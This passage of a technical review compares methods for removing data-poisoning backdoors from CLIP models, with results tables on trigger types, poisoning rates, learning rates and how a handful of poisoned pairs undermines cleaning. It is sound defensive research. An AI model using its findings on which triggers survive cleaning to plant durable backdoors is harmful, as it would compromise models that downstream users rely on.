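According to a more specific explanation from Singh and colleagues, the self-supervised loss removes a backdoor only when the image alterations resemble the trigger. The loss pulls each photo towards its altered copy, which teaches the encoder to ignore whatever the alteration changed. If the alteration adds something like the trigger, the encoder learns to ignore the trigger as well. Otherwise, the loss doesn't directly affect how the encoder responds to the trigger, even when multiplied by 1,000.

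Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's image alterations reduced ASR from 61.8% to 0.1% on a model with the Blended-Stripes backdoor, which covers the whole image with faint stripes. Clean accuracy was 53.1% without the extra alteration and 53.3% with it. In retrieval on COCO, ASR dropped from 76.0% to 1.4%.

The same change did little to remove the Blended-Text backdoor, whose trigger is the word "Watermarked". ASR fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%, and clean accuracy went from 53.3% to 52.9%. An encoder that learns to ignore stripes evidently doesn't learn to ignore other structured patterns as well.

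The stripes experiment is also evidence that CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss does some cleaning. In CleanCLIP's formula, the altered images appear only in that loss, and changing them was enough to remove almost all of the backdoor.

Singh and colleagues point out that this kind of cleaning is easy when the defender knows the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it would have to include every pattern an attacker might choose, which isn't feasible.

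Their results with CleanCLIP's usual alterations also fit the explanation, up to a point. Singh and colleagues cleaned two versions of OpenAI's model with $\lambda_2=1$ and got similar clean accuracy on every trigger, about 53% for ResNet-50 and 55% for ViT-B/32. ASR before and after cleaning was as follows:

| Trigger | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet (noise patch) | 99.2% → 14.5% | 89.9% → 6.4% |
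| BadNet-Stripes | 99.8% → 62.3% | 99.1% → 86.8% |
| Blended (noise overlay) | 99.4% → 19.5% | 50.9% → 0.1% |
| Blended-Stripes | 95.6% → 61.8% | 99.8% → 15.2% |
| Blended-Triangles | 85.7% → 48.7% | 99.7% → 91.4% |
| Blended-Text | 95.6% → 42.4% | 99.8% → 62.9% |

On both models, CleanCLIP left a lower ASR for the two noise triggers than for any of the structured ones. Singh and colleagues think this is most likely because AutoAugment, which supplies the image alterations, includes random noise. But its standard ImageNet version uses operations such as rotation, shearing, posterising and inverting colours, and adds no random noise. If resemblance between the triggers and the alterations matters here, it must be looser than that. Perhaps operations that distort fine detail also make the encoder less sensitive to noise, but the experiments don't test this. WaNet resembles the alterations more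 clearly, since it warps the image much as shearing and rotation do, and CleanCLIP reduced its ASR to 0.0% on ResNet-50.

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, however, because results vary widely even when the trigger and the alterations stay the same. Blended-Stripes kept an ASR of 61.8% on ResNet-50 but only 15.2% on ViT-B/32. The order was reversed for Blended-Triangles, with 48.7% on ResNet-50 and 91.4% on ViT-B/32. The target also matters. With BadNet-Stripes on ResNet-50, ASR after CleanCLIP was 62.3% for the target "banana", 37.7% for "refrigerator" and 72.9% for "strawberry".

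The triggers also differ in strength. The noise overlay makes up 20% of each blended image, for example, and the stripes only 3%, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of structure. The experiment with added stripes is better evidence because it changed only the alterations. It shows that a close match between alteration and trigger can be enough to remove a backdoor, but not that a match is always necessary.

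### Models already trained with the self-supervised loss

The self-supervised loss may also have less effect on a model previously trained with it. Such a model already embeds photos close to their altered copies, so there is little left to correct, and raising $\lambda_2$ multiplies a small gradient. More training with the multimodal loss changes little for the same reason.

Verma et al. tested cleaning on models originally trained with both the multimodal and self-supervised losses. They fine-tuned these models with each loss alone and with an equal mix of the two, trying many learning rates. In all three cases, lowering ASR caused a large drop in accuracy. The 45% relative drop mentioned earlier was the best result for the equal mix on one of these models, which had been trained on 6 million pairs.

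Verma et al. tested whether cleaning failed because it used the same losses as the original training. They added a third loss, which trained the image encoder to sort the trusted images into 1,000 groups. The groups came from clustering the model's own image embeddings in one version and from SigLIP in another. SigLIP is a much stronger model that classifies 83.08% of ImageNet images correctly without training on its categories. They call the SigLIP version a cheating experiment, meant to find out how well such a method could work. Adding the third loss didn't clean the model either.

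This result is evidence that adding a loss the model wasn't previously trained with isn't enough to clean it. Learning to group ordinary images better doesn't train the encoder to ignore the trigger. The extra loss can therefore change the image embeddings considerably while leaving the response to the trigger intact.

### When a higher weight is worth using

Raising $\lambda_2$ is most justified when the image augmentations already make the encoder less sensitive to the trigger and the multimodal loss still has enough weight to maintain the alignment. The noise overlay in the 2023 sweep seems to have met both conditions. Even there, raising $\lambda_2$ from 0 to 1, which weights the two losses equally, lowered ASR by about 89 points, and raising it further could lower ASR by only about 10 more. Leaving $\lambda_2$ at 1 therefore sacrifices little protection against this kind of trigger.

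On the striped patch, where the alterations didn't help, a higher weight only reduced the influence of the multimodal loss, which lowered accuracy without helping to remove the backdoor. Changing the alterations looks more promising than changing the weight, since adding stripes removed the striped overlay without reducing accuracy. But the defender has to guess the right kind of pattern, as the result for the text overlay shows.

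A defender can't tell from clean accuracy which of these situations applies. Raising $\lambda_2$ until accuracy begins to drop would show only how much self-supervised training the model can undergo without losing accuracy, and the backdoor could by then be gone or as strong as before.

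## Learning rate and number of epochs

The learning rate, its schedule and the number of steps limit how far fine-tuning moves the model's parameters, while the loss weights influence the direction. Researchers who searched over many learning rates removed the backdoor from some models without losing any accuracy, but on others the best setting they found reduced accuracy by almost half.

### How far the weights can move

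AdamW changes each weight at step $t$ by about

$$\Delta w_t=-\eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients and $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. The fraction is close to 1 or −1 when recent gradients agree and close to 0 when they cancel out. The learning rate is therefore roughly the furthest that a weight can move in one step. If the rate falls from a peak $\eta_{\max}$ to zero along half a cosine wave over $T$ steps, the furthest a weight can move in the whole run is about

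$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\approx\tfrac12\,\eta_{\max}T$$

With CleanCLIP's default peak of 1e-5 and about 15,600 steps, this limit is 0.078. Most weights in networks of this kind are no larger than a few hundredths, so a movement of that size would be drastic. Real weights move much less, because different batches pull them in different directions. If the direction of every step were random, the typical movement would be about

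$$\eta_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac38\,T}$$

or 0.0008 for the same run, a hundredth of the limit.

The two formulas suggest that raising the learning rate and lengthening the run have different effects. Doubling either one doubles the steady movement, but doubling the learning rate also doubles the random movement, while doubling the number of steps increases it by only about 40%. A long run at a modest rate should therefore favour changes that are consistent across many batches, while a short run at a high rate adds more noise.

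Small changes to the model can leave a backdoor in place because attack success rate (ASR) depends only on which class has the highest similarity. Suppose a dog photo has a similarity of 0.25 with the dog caption and 0.23 with the wolf caption. With the trigger added, its similarity is 0.35 with the banana caption and 0.20 with the dog caption. A change of 0.03 in one similarity is enough for the model to misclassify the clean photo as a wolf, but it will still classify the triggered photo as a banana until the gap of 0.15 closes. Accuracy can therefore fall while ASR stays near 100%.

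The multimodal loss corrects the confusion between dogs and wolves, because the trusted pairs include both animals with the right captions. It doesn't maintain the gap in favour of "banana", because no trusted image contains the trigger. If the weights move far enough, the response to the trigger may fade while training reinforces the ordinary associations. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network tends to lose abilities that its current training data don't exercise.

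The model can lose ordinary abilities in the same way. OpenAI's model learned its features from 400 million pairs, and 100,000 trusted pairs can't cover all of them. At a high learning rate, training may damage those features faster than the trusted pairs can restore them.

### Earlier evidence from text and image classifiers

Researchers knew that the learning rate affects backdoors before anyone tried to clean CLIP. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) credits earlier work by Kurita and colleagues with showing that changing the learning rate or batch size can remove a backdoor from a language model. Li, Song and colleagues tested this with backdoors that respond to rare strings such as "cf". They poisoned their models at a learning rate of 2e-5, then fine-tuned them on clean movie reviews at 1e-4 for three epochs. After fine-tuning,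 two existing attacks changed the model's classification of only 12% and 18% of reviews, compared with 9% for a model without a backdoor.

The attack that Li and colleagues designed survived the same fine-tuning much better, with a success rate of 56.5%. Fine-tuning mainly changes a network's upper layers, so they trained the lower layers to respond to the trigger as well. The total change in the weights therefore only partly explains whether a backdoor survives, because fine-tuning can change a network a good deal without reaching the layers that hold the backdoor.

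Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found that high learning rates tend to make image classifiers forget triggers, while low ones tend to preserve accuracy. Their method, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the rate from a low base to a high peak and lowers it again, with lower peaks after about ten epochs. On a model for the ten-class benchmark CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a BadNet-type backdoor from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 9.6% in three epochs, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

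The cleaned classifiers kept some trace of the backdoor despite their low ASR. When Sha and colleagues trained a cleaned model on poisoned data again, the same backdoor returned to an ASR of 93.5% within two epochs, while a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level.

These defenders had an easier task than someone cleaning CLIP because they had labelled examples of the classes they cared about. In one setting that Sha and colleagues tested, the defenders also had a clean copy of the model's whole training set. A CLIP model, by contrast, has to remain accurate on categories that may hardly appear in the cleaning data.

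### CleanCLIP's own learning rates

Bansal and colleagues used learning rates as far apart as 1e-6 and 5e-4 for CleanCLIP. Their results on BadNet were as follows:

| Model | Cleaning data | Peak learning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, poisoned by fine-tuning | 250,000 pairs from CC3M | 1e-6 | 58.4% → 57% | 94.6% → 17% |
| Trained from scratch on CC3M | 100,000 pairs from CC3M | 1e-5 | 19.06% → 18.10% | 99.94% → 10.46% |
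| Trained from scratch on CC3M | 100,000 pairs from COCO | 5e-4 | 19.06% → 15.03% | 99.94% → 29.31% |
| Trained from scratch on CC3M | 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions | 5e-4 | 19.06% → 15.14% | 99.94% → 2.5% |

The strongest model was cleaned at the lowest learning rate. It lost little accuracy, but its attack success rate (ASR) of 17% is more than three times the 5% limit that Verma et al. set. Singh and colleagues cleaned their own poisoned version of OpenAI's ResNet-50 at a peak rate 20 times higher, 2e-5, although for fewer steps than CleanCLIP's default. Their model ended with an ASR of 14.5% and a clean accuracy of 53.0%. The higher rate went with a much larger loss of accuracy and only a slightly lower ASR, but the comparison is rough because the two teams poisoned their models separately.

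Bansal and colleagues had used the highest rate, 5e-4, to train the model from scratch. Cleaning at that rate is close to retraining it on a far smaller dataset, which may explain why the model lost about 4 points of accuracy with both sets of captions. But the ASR after cleaning differed widely between the two sets. With COCO it was almost three times as high as at the default rate, even though the learning rate was 50 times higher. The self-supervised loss also had a weight of 8 in these runs, so combining a high learning rate with a high weight didn't guarantee that the backdoor would be removed.

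The learning rate also complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues trained the image encoder on labelled ImageNet photos and reduced ASR to 0%, but they used a rate of 1e-4, ten times CleanCLIP's default. Even with half as many steps, the weights could move about five times as far. The higher rate, rather than the labels, may explain part of the backdoor removal.

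### A wider search

Verma et al. tested whether CleanCLIP works equally well on models with different training histories. They trained some models with only the multimodal loss and others with both the multimodal and self-supervised losses, which tends to give higher zero-shot accuracy. They poisoned 0.05% of the training pairs (1,500 of 3 million or 3,000 of 6 million) with a BadNet patch and a caption about bananas. For models trained from scratch with this trigger, every ASR they list is above 99%.

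They cleaned each model by fine-tuning it with CleanCLIP on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs, with a batch size of 128 and equal loss weights. CleanCLIP's default of 10 epochs with a batch size of 64 takes the same number of steps, so the learning rate is the main difference from Bansal and colleagues' settings.

Their main text mentions between 8 and 14 learning rates, but the appendix lists many more for some models:

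| Model | Learning rates |
|---|---|
| 3 million pairs, either kind of training | 13 rates from 1e-5 to 4e-3, seven of them between 1e-4 and 4e-4 |
| 6 million pairs, multimodal loss only | 12 rates from 1e-9 to 3e-5 |
| 6 million pairs, both losses | 23 rates from 1e-9 to 3e-3 |
| OpenAI's model, poisoned with the multimodal loss only | 69 rates from 1e-8 to 5e-5 |
| OpenAI's model, poisoned with both losses | 85 entries, some repeated, from 1e-8 to 5e-3 |
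| Label-consistent trigger, multimodal loss only | 44 rates from 1e-8 to 5e-5 |
| Label-consistent trigger, both losses | 71 rates from 1e-8 to 7e-3 |

At the lowest rate, no weight could move by more than about 0.000008, so those runs could hardly change the model. At 4e-3, the limit is about 31, which is hundreds of times the size of a typical weight and enough to destroy the model. The useful settings lie between these extremes. With one candidate per epoch, the 69 rates produced 1,380 candidates for a single model.

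The table below gives the most accurate candidate with an ASR of at most 5% in each case. The accuracies marked "about" follow from the relative changes that Verma et al. report:

| Model | Losses in training or poisoning | Accuracy before | Best accuracy at ASR ≤ 5% | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | Multimodal | 16.00% | 16.49% | +3% |
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | Both | 17.04% | 14.16% | −17% |
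| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | Multimodal | 23.76% | 24.04% | +1% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | Both | 23.86% | 13.05% | −45% |
| Same, label-consistent trigger | Multimodal | 22.96% | about 25% | +10% |
| Same, label-consistent trigger | Both | 23.09% | about 19% | −16% |
| OpenAI's model | Multimodal | 60.30% | about 50% | −17% |
| OpenAI's model | Both | 59.81% | about 40% | −33% |
| Vision Transformer, 6 million pairs | Multimodal | – | – | −30% |
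| Vision Transformer, 6 million pairs | Both | – | – | −41% |

In three cases there was no trade-off, because the cleaned model was more accurate than the poisoned one. All three were ResNet-50 models that Verma et al. had trained from scratch with only the multimodal loss. These models were first trained with the self-supervised loss during cleaning, which may explain the gain.

On the model trained on 3 million pairs, the search did better than Bansal and colleagues did with CleanCLIP's default learning rate on a similar model, which still had an ASR of 10.46% after cleaning. Tuning the learning rate can apparently make cleaning succeed where the default rate falls slightly short, at least for someone who can measure ASR.

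Verma et al. conclude that the losses used in the original training decide whether CleanCLIP works. Models trained with both losses lost more accuracy in every pair, but training with only the multimodal loss wasn't enough for a good result, as OpenAI's model and the Vision Transformer still lost 17% and 30% of their accuracy.

For OpenAI's model, the length of the poisoning may be part of the reason. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned it for five epochs on 500,000 pairs, which exposed it to poisoned images 7,500 times. Verma et al. used 6 million pairs and up to 64 epochs, for as many as 192,000 exposures. A backdoor reinforced that often may be harder to remove. The two teams also aimed for different ASRs, and lowering the ASR from 17% to 5% may account for much of the extra loss of accuracy.

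A backdoor's initial strength didn't predict how hard it would be to remove. The version of OpenAI's model poisoned with both losses had a lower ASR before cleaning than the other version (90.24% vs. 99.20%), but it lost twice as large a share of its accuracy.

The two kinds of model differed in more than the loss, however. Verma et al. used batches of 256 for the multimodal loss alone and 128 for the two losses together, so the second kind of model received twice as many updates per epoch. When training from scratch on 6 million pairs, they also chose the most accurate checkpoint of the first kind of model and the checkpoint of the second kind that was closest to it in accuracy. The two models therefore had similar accuracy before cleaning, but the second was more accurate at another point in its training. The extra updates and the choice of checkpoint could both have affected how strongly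 the models had learned the backdoor, and the experiments don't separate these effects from that of the loss.

The unequal ranges of learning rates are less of a problem for the main conclusion. On 6 million pairs, the models trained with both losses were tried with nearly twice as many rates as the others, and their range extended 100 times higher. They still did worse, despite having more chances to succeed.

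The search also bears on the claim by Singh and colleagues that CleanCLIP works because of its learning rate and not its loss. Verma et al. tried the multimodal loss and the self-supervised loss separately on the models that CleanCLIP had cleaned well. Each could lower ASR, but only with a large drop in accuracy. This supports part of the claim, because it shows that moving the weights far enough can weaken a backdoor even with a loss that hardly affects it at the default learning rate. But only the two losses together removed the backdoor from these models and preserved accuracy, so the learning rate isn't the whole explanation.

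All these results concern one cleaning method and one target, "banana". Both triggers are small patches of random noise, and the models trained from scratch reached at most about 24% accuracy. The search did not include the striped and overlaid triggers, on which Singh and colleagues got uneven results with CleanCLIP.

### What happens as training continues

Verma et al. plotted accuracy and ASR after every epoch of each run. On the model trained on 6 million pairs with only the multimodal loss, ASR fell smoothly and accuracy stayed high. Both levelled off by the end of each run, and further training would hardly have changed them. Higher learning rates lowered ASR further without reducing accuracy, at least up to 3e-5, the highest rate they tried on that model.

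Runs on the model trained with both losses were much less regular. In the three runs that Verma et al. show in detail, the best model appeared partway through, and the last model had lower accuracy and higher ASR than an earlier one. Higher learning rates lowered ASR but could also reduce accuracy.

ASR can rise during training on clean data, so a low ASR at one point in a run doesn't guarantee a low ASR later. The rise may seem odd, since nothing in the data reinforces the response to the trigger. One possible explanation is that early training at a high learning rate disturbs the alignment between images and text, so that triggered images no longer end up near captions about bananas. As the rate falls, the multimodal loss restores the alignment, which could also bring back the link to bananas if the image encoder still responds to the trigger. Verma et al. don't test this explanation.

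Fine-tuning for up to 100 epochs preserved more accuracy, but the loss was still substantial. Verma et al. tested this on the model trained on 6 million pairs with both losses, using 13 learning rates from 1e-5 to 5e-4. Among the results with an ASR of at most 5%, the best lost 24% of the model's original accuracy and ended at about 18%, while the best from the 20-epoch search lost 45% and ended at 13.05%.

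Verma et al. count the longer training as a failure because the loss is still large, but it is the biggest improvement on this model for which they give a figure. This fits the idea that a long run at a modest learning rate does less damage than a short run at a high one. Part of the gain may come from having more models to choose from, since the longer runs produced roughly 2,000 candidates and the original search produced 460. They stopped at 100 epochs, so it isn't clear whether longer training would reduce the loss further.

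The longer runs are consistent with the finding that extra epochs can make a model worse, because changing the number of epochs also changes the learning rate throughout training. With a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls to almost zero by the end of a 20-epoch run, but it is still at about 90% of its peak after epoch 20 of a 100-epoch run. A defender who stops a long run early therefore gets a different model than a short run would produce.

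### More data and other remedies

Doubling the cleaning data to 200,000 pairs provided little evidence about whether more data helps, because the experiment also used different learning rates. To get an ASR of at most 5%, the model trained with both losses had to lose about 90% of its accuracy, twice the drop with half the data. But only two of the 14 rates in this experiment were above 3e-5 (1e-4 and 1e-3), compared with 12 of the 23 in the original search. If the useful rates lay between or just below those two, the second search would have missed them.

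Three other remedies also failed on models trained with both losses. For one of them, the loss based on sorting images into groups, Verma et al. tried eight weights from 0.1 to 50 and up to nine learning rates. They take its failure as a sign that the backdoor was more firmly embedded.

Another remedy, heavy regularisation, adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}+\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

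Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cleaning loss, $\theta$ is all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, including those that respond to the trigger, while the cleaning loss should preserve those needed for ordinary images. Verma et al. added the penalty to the multimodal loss, the self-supervised loss and the two together. They tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 100, each with eight learning rates, but no combination succeeded.

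The third remedy, shrink-and-perturb, disturbs the model before fine-tuning begins:

$$\theta\leftarrow\lambda\theta+p,\qquad p\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Verma et al. also tried changing the weights before fine-tuning, by scaling them all down by a factor $\lambda$ and adding random noise of size $\sigma$. They made 75 versions of the model this way, chose the most accurate one with an attack success rate (ASR) below 15%, and fine-tuned it at eight learning rates. The chosen model had already lost most of its backdoor, so fine-tuning only had to restore its accuracy and lower ASR a little further. None of the resulting models had both low ASR and roughly the original accuracy.

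All three remedies move the weights further than CleanCLIP does, or in different directions. Their failure suggests that moving the weights a long way isn't enough if the method doesn't distinguish the response to the trigger from the features needed for ordinary images. Increasing the weight on the self-supervised loss didn't clean the model either.

### Poisoned pairs in the cleaning data

The argument that a backdoor wears away during cleaning assumes that nothing in the cleaning data reinforces it. Verma et al. tested a slight violation of this assumption by including 5 or 10 poisoned pairs among the 100,000 used for cleaning. That is still only one-tenth or one-fifth of the poisoning rate in the data used to train the models.

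Five pairs were enough to spoil the cleaning. Models trained with only the multimodal loss could keep their accuracy, but their ASR stayed at around 30 to 50%. The model trained with both losses on 6 million pairs reached an ASR of 5% or less only after losing about 80% of its accuracy. For the model trained with both losses on 3 million pairs, ASR never fell below 90%.

The last result may partly reflect the choice of learning rates. For the models trained on 3 million pairs, Verma et al. tried rates only up to 3e-5 with poisoned cleaning data, compared with up to 4e-3 with clean data. The other results don't depend on that limit in the same way, because the rates for the model trained with both losses on 6 million pairs went up to 7e-4.

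A few poisoned pairs can have so much influence because they are the only ones that directly train the response to the trigger. An epoch has about 780 steps, so with five poisoned pairs the model trains on one roughly every 156 steps, or 100 times over 20 epochs. Clean pairs weaken the response only as a side effect. Training for longer gives the clean pairs more time to weaken it, but also repeats the poisoned pairs more times.

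Few defenders could rule out contamination at this level by sampling carefully. If a source contains one poisoned pair in 20,000, a random sample of 100,000 pairs will contain five on average and has less than a 1% chance of containing none. For the sample to have a 90% chance of containing none, the rate in the source could be no higher than about one in a million. If the cleaning data comes from the same kind of web source as the original training data, the rate could easily be higher than that, particularly if the attacker's pages are still online.

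Verma et al. advise developers who train on web data to use only the multimodal loss, so that they can clean the model later even if the cleaning data contain a few poisoned pairs. However, an ASR of 30 to 50% is above the 5% limit they set for a clean model. The advice also doesn't help someone who has already downloaded a model, because they can't change how its developer trained it.

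## Cleaning losses that push the model away from its poisoned state

CleanCLIP's loss has no term for how far the model moves from the poisoned weights, so that distance depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. PAR includes the distance in the loss, so the defender can set it directly. Three other methods leave it out of the loss and instead change the captions (CleanerCLIP), the choice of training pairs (EftCLIP) or the images (GARD).

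### The PAR loss

PAR keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and compares its embeddings with those of the model in training. If $I_j$ is the current embedding of image $j$ and $I_j^P$ is the frozen copy's embedding of the same image, the mean squared distance over a batch of $N$ images is

$$S_I=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^P\rVert^2$$

The same formula for captions gives $S_T$. The perturbation term averages the two distances but counts each one only while it is no larger than a threshold $\tau$:

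$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}=\tfrac12\left(\mathbf 1[S_I\le\tau]\,S_I+\mathbf 1[S_T\le\tau]\,S_T\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}$$

Because of the minus sign, fine-tuning can lower the total loss by increasing the distance. Once both distances exceed $\tau$, only the multimodal loss remains, and it restores the match between images and captions. If a distance falls back below $\tau$ in a later batch, the perturbation term applies again.

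Singh and colleagues assume that a large enough change to the model destroys the link between the trigger and its target, while the trusted pairs rebuild the ordinary links. The loss does not depend on any assumption about what the trigger looks like. Each step takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary CLIP training because of the extra pass through the frozen copy. CleanCLIP takes the same amount per step because it also embeds the altered images and captions.

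### What a threshold of 2.15 means

All embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Averaged over a batch, this gives

$$S_I=2-2\bar c$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean similarity between new and old embeddings. $S_I$ is 0 at the start, 2 when the new embeddings are on average at right angles to the old ones, and 4 when they point in the opposite direction. Singh and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.15, which corresponds to a mean similarity of $1-2.15/2=-0.075$, or an angle of about 94 degrees. In the model that Carlini and Terzis examined, unrelated images had an average similarity of about 0.1, which is a distance of only 1.8. PAR therefore moves a photo's embedding about as far from its old position as if it belonged to an unrelated photo, or slightly further.

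Such a large change doesn't have to reduce accuracy, because zero-shot classification uses only the similarities between images and captions. Reversing the direction of every image and text embedding would raise both distances to 4 without changing any prediction. But triggered images would stay just as close to captions about bananas, so the backdoor would survive despite the large distances. PAR works only if fine-tuning breaks associations as it reaches the required distance. The trusted pairs must then repair the ordinary associations but not the one with the trigger, and only experiments can show whether all this happens.

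The perturbation term pushes an image's new embedding away from its old one with a strength proportional to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The push is zero at the start, when the two embeddings coincide, and strongest at a right angle. The multimodal loss and random changes to the images start the movement, and the perturbation term then accelerates it.

### The training run

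Singh and colleagues ran PAR for 10 epochs on 250,000 pairs in batches of 2,048 (about 1,220 steps). The learning rate falls linearly from 3e-5 to 3e-6 over the first five epochs, then along a cosine curve to 1e-9 over the last five. As before, the sum of the learning rates limits how far any weight can move. This limit is about 0.011 for PAR, compared with about 0.049 for their CleanCLIP runs, and more than 90% of PAR's total comes from the first five epochs. PAR can still rotate the embeddings by 90 degrees within this smaller limit, presumably because the perturbation term pushes in a consistent direction from batch to batch.

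On a ResNet-50 model with the Blended-Text backdoor, the multimodal loss rises quickly at first, as the embeddings move away from their old positions and images and captions become less aligned. The loss begins to fall when the distance reaches the threshold. ASR falls during both phases, from 95.6% before cleaning to 18.1% at the end. In some of the CleanCLIP runs by Verma et al., ASR rose again later in training. Its continued fall here suggests that PAR weakened the model's response to the trigger and not just the alignment.

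The schedule matters more than Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated two of their experiments with CleanCLIP's cosine schedule and a peak rate of 2e-5, and concluded that the schedule has little effect:

| Trigger (ResNet-50) | PAR's schedule (accuracy / ASR) | CleanCLIP's schedule (accuracy / ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet-Stripes | 53.0% / 42.4% | 53.1% / 51.5% |
| Blended-Stripes | 53.5% / 0.1% | 55.1% / 25.4% |

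PAR left a lower ASR than CleanCLIP's 62.3% and 61.8% with either schedule. But on Blended-Stripes, PAR met the 5% limit of Verma et al. with only one of the schedules and far exceeded it with the other.

PAR also alters training images, though less drastically than CleanCLIP. It adds Gaussian noise with a probability of one half and, with the same probability, blanks out a patch covering 0.5 to 1% of the image. On Blended-Stripes, blank patches alone gave an accuracy of 52.4% and an ASR of 18.7%, while noise alone gave 50.9% and 0.2%. Most of the protection against this trigger therefore depends on the noise, perhaps because it obscures stripes that make up only 3% of the image. PAR makes no explicit assumption about the trigger, but its noise may still make it better at removing faint patterns.

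### How Singh and colleagues chose the threshold

Singh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on the BadNet-Stripes model, which they used for all their tuning. They chose 2.15 to roughly match CleanCLIP's clean accuracy, so that the two methods would differ only in ASR, and used the same threshold for the other triggers.

They had already tuned CleanCLIP on the same model, with these results:

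| Epochs | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1e-5 | 256 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 2e-5 | 512 | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 2e-5 | 256 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 3e-5 | 256 | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 2e-5 | 256 | 49.7% | 33.0% |

The selected run had 53.0% accuracy. Raising the learning rate from 2e-5 to 3e-5 lowered ASR by another 45.5 points and accuracy by 3.2, or about 14 points of ASR for each point of accuracy. A defender who cared more about security might well prefer the higher rate.

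Their comparison of the two trade-offs varies $\tau$ for PAR but only the self-supervised weight for CleanCLIP, which hardly affects ASR on this trigger. Varying CleanCLIP's learning rate would have produced a much better curve, though PAR's ASR is still about 20 points lower at 53.0% accuracy. With a larger $\tau$, PAR removed this backdoor completely from ResNet-50, with what Singh and colleagues describe as only a small further loss of accuracy.

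PAR's lead doesn't come entirely from its loss, since it also trains on each trusted pair twice as many times as CleanCLIP does (10 epochs rather than five). But training CleanCLIP for longer wouldn't obviously help, because its 10-epoch run did worse on both measures than the five-epoch run at 3e-5.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives clean accuracy and ASR for ResNet-50. RoCLIP was designed as a defence for training from scratch, and Singh and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuning.

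| Trigger | Poisoned model | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 57.5% / 99.2% | 47.4% / 75.1% | 53.0% / 14.5% | 53.3% / 6.3% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 57.6% / 99.8% | 48.2% / 82.0% | 53.0% / 62.3% | 53.0% / 42.4% |
| Blended | 57.7% / 99.4% | 47.9% / 1.5% | 53.4% / 19.5% | 53.6% / 0.0% |
| Blended-Stripes | 57.6% / 95.6% | 47.9% / 7.0% | 53.1% / 61.8% | 53.5% / 0.1% |
| Blended-Triangles | 57.4% / 85.7% | 47.2% / 37.1% | 52.9% / 48.7% | 52.9% / 10.3% |
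| Blended-Text | 56.9% / 95.6% | 47.2% / 59.1% | 53.3% / 42.4% | 53.4% / 18.1% |
| WaNet | 57.7% / 99.2% | 47.2% / 2.0% | 52.9% / 0.0% | 54.4% / 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 58.6% / 98.8% | – | 53.8% / 40.1% | 53.4% / 30.4% |

On seven of the eight triggers, PAR was at least as good as CleanCLIP on both ASR and accuracy. On BadCLIP, the exception, PAR had a lower ASR but lost 0.4 points more accuracy, which is within the usual variation between runs. The largest gap was on Blended-Stripes, where CleanCLIP left an ASR of 61.8% at almost the same accuracy as PAR. Different tuning is unlikely to explain this gap.

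On ViT-B/32, Singh and colleagues left out RoCLIP and WaNet:

| Trigger | Poisoned model | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 59.6% / 89.9% | 55.1% / 6.4% | 55.5% / 0.1% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 59.8% / 99.1% | 54.7% / 86.8% | 54.4% / 50.1% |
| Blended | 58.6% / 50.9% | 55.0% / 0.1% | 55.5% / 0.0% |
| Blended-Stripes | 59.7% / 99.8% | 55.0% / 15.2% | 54.6% / 0.1% |
| Blended-Triangles | 58.9% / 99.7% | 54.6% / 91.4% | 54.9% / 15.9% |
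| Blended-Text | 59.3% / 99.8% | 54.7% / 62.9% | 56.1% / 37.3% |
| BadCLIP | 59.9% / 95.0% | 55.2% / 19.6% | 54.7% / 18.2% |

PAR improves the trade-off between backdoor removal and zero-shot accuracy on most of these models, but it doesn't always remove the backdoor. It reduced ASR to 5% or less in six of the 15 combinations of trigger and encoder, while CleanCLIP did so in two. The striped patch still had an ASR of 42 to 50% after PAR, and PAR was barely better than CleanCLIP against BadCLIP on ViT-B/32.

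PAR removed the striped-patch backdoor more thoroughly when less of the training data was poisoned. When Singh and colleagues poisoned 0.25% of the pairs instead of 0.5%, PAR left an ASR of 19% and CleanCLIP left 40%. They tried PAR on only one model trained from scratch, which had a Blended backdoor. ASR fell from 91.3% to 0.0% and accuracy rose from 5.9% to 6.1%, but results from a model with 6% accuracy are weak evidence of how PAR would work on a more accurate one.

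### Why RoCLIP did badly

RoCLIP breaks up poisoned pairs during training. After every few ordinary steps, it takes a step that pairs altered images with captions retrieved from a changing pool instead of their own. RoCLIP is meant to work on poisoned data, so Singh and colleagues ran it for 24 epochs on 400,000 pairs that still included 2,000 poisoned ones.

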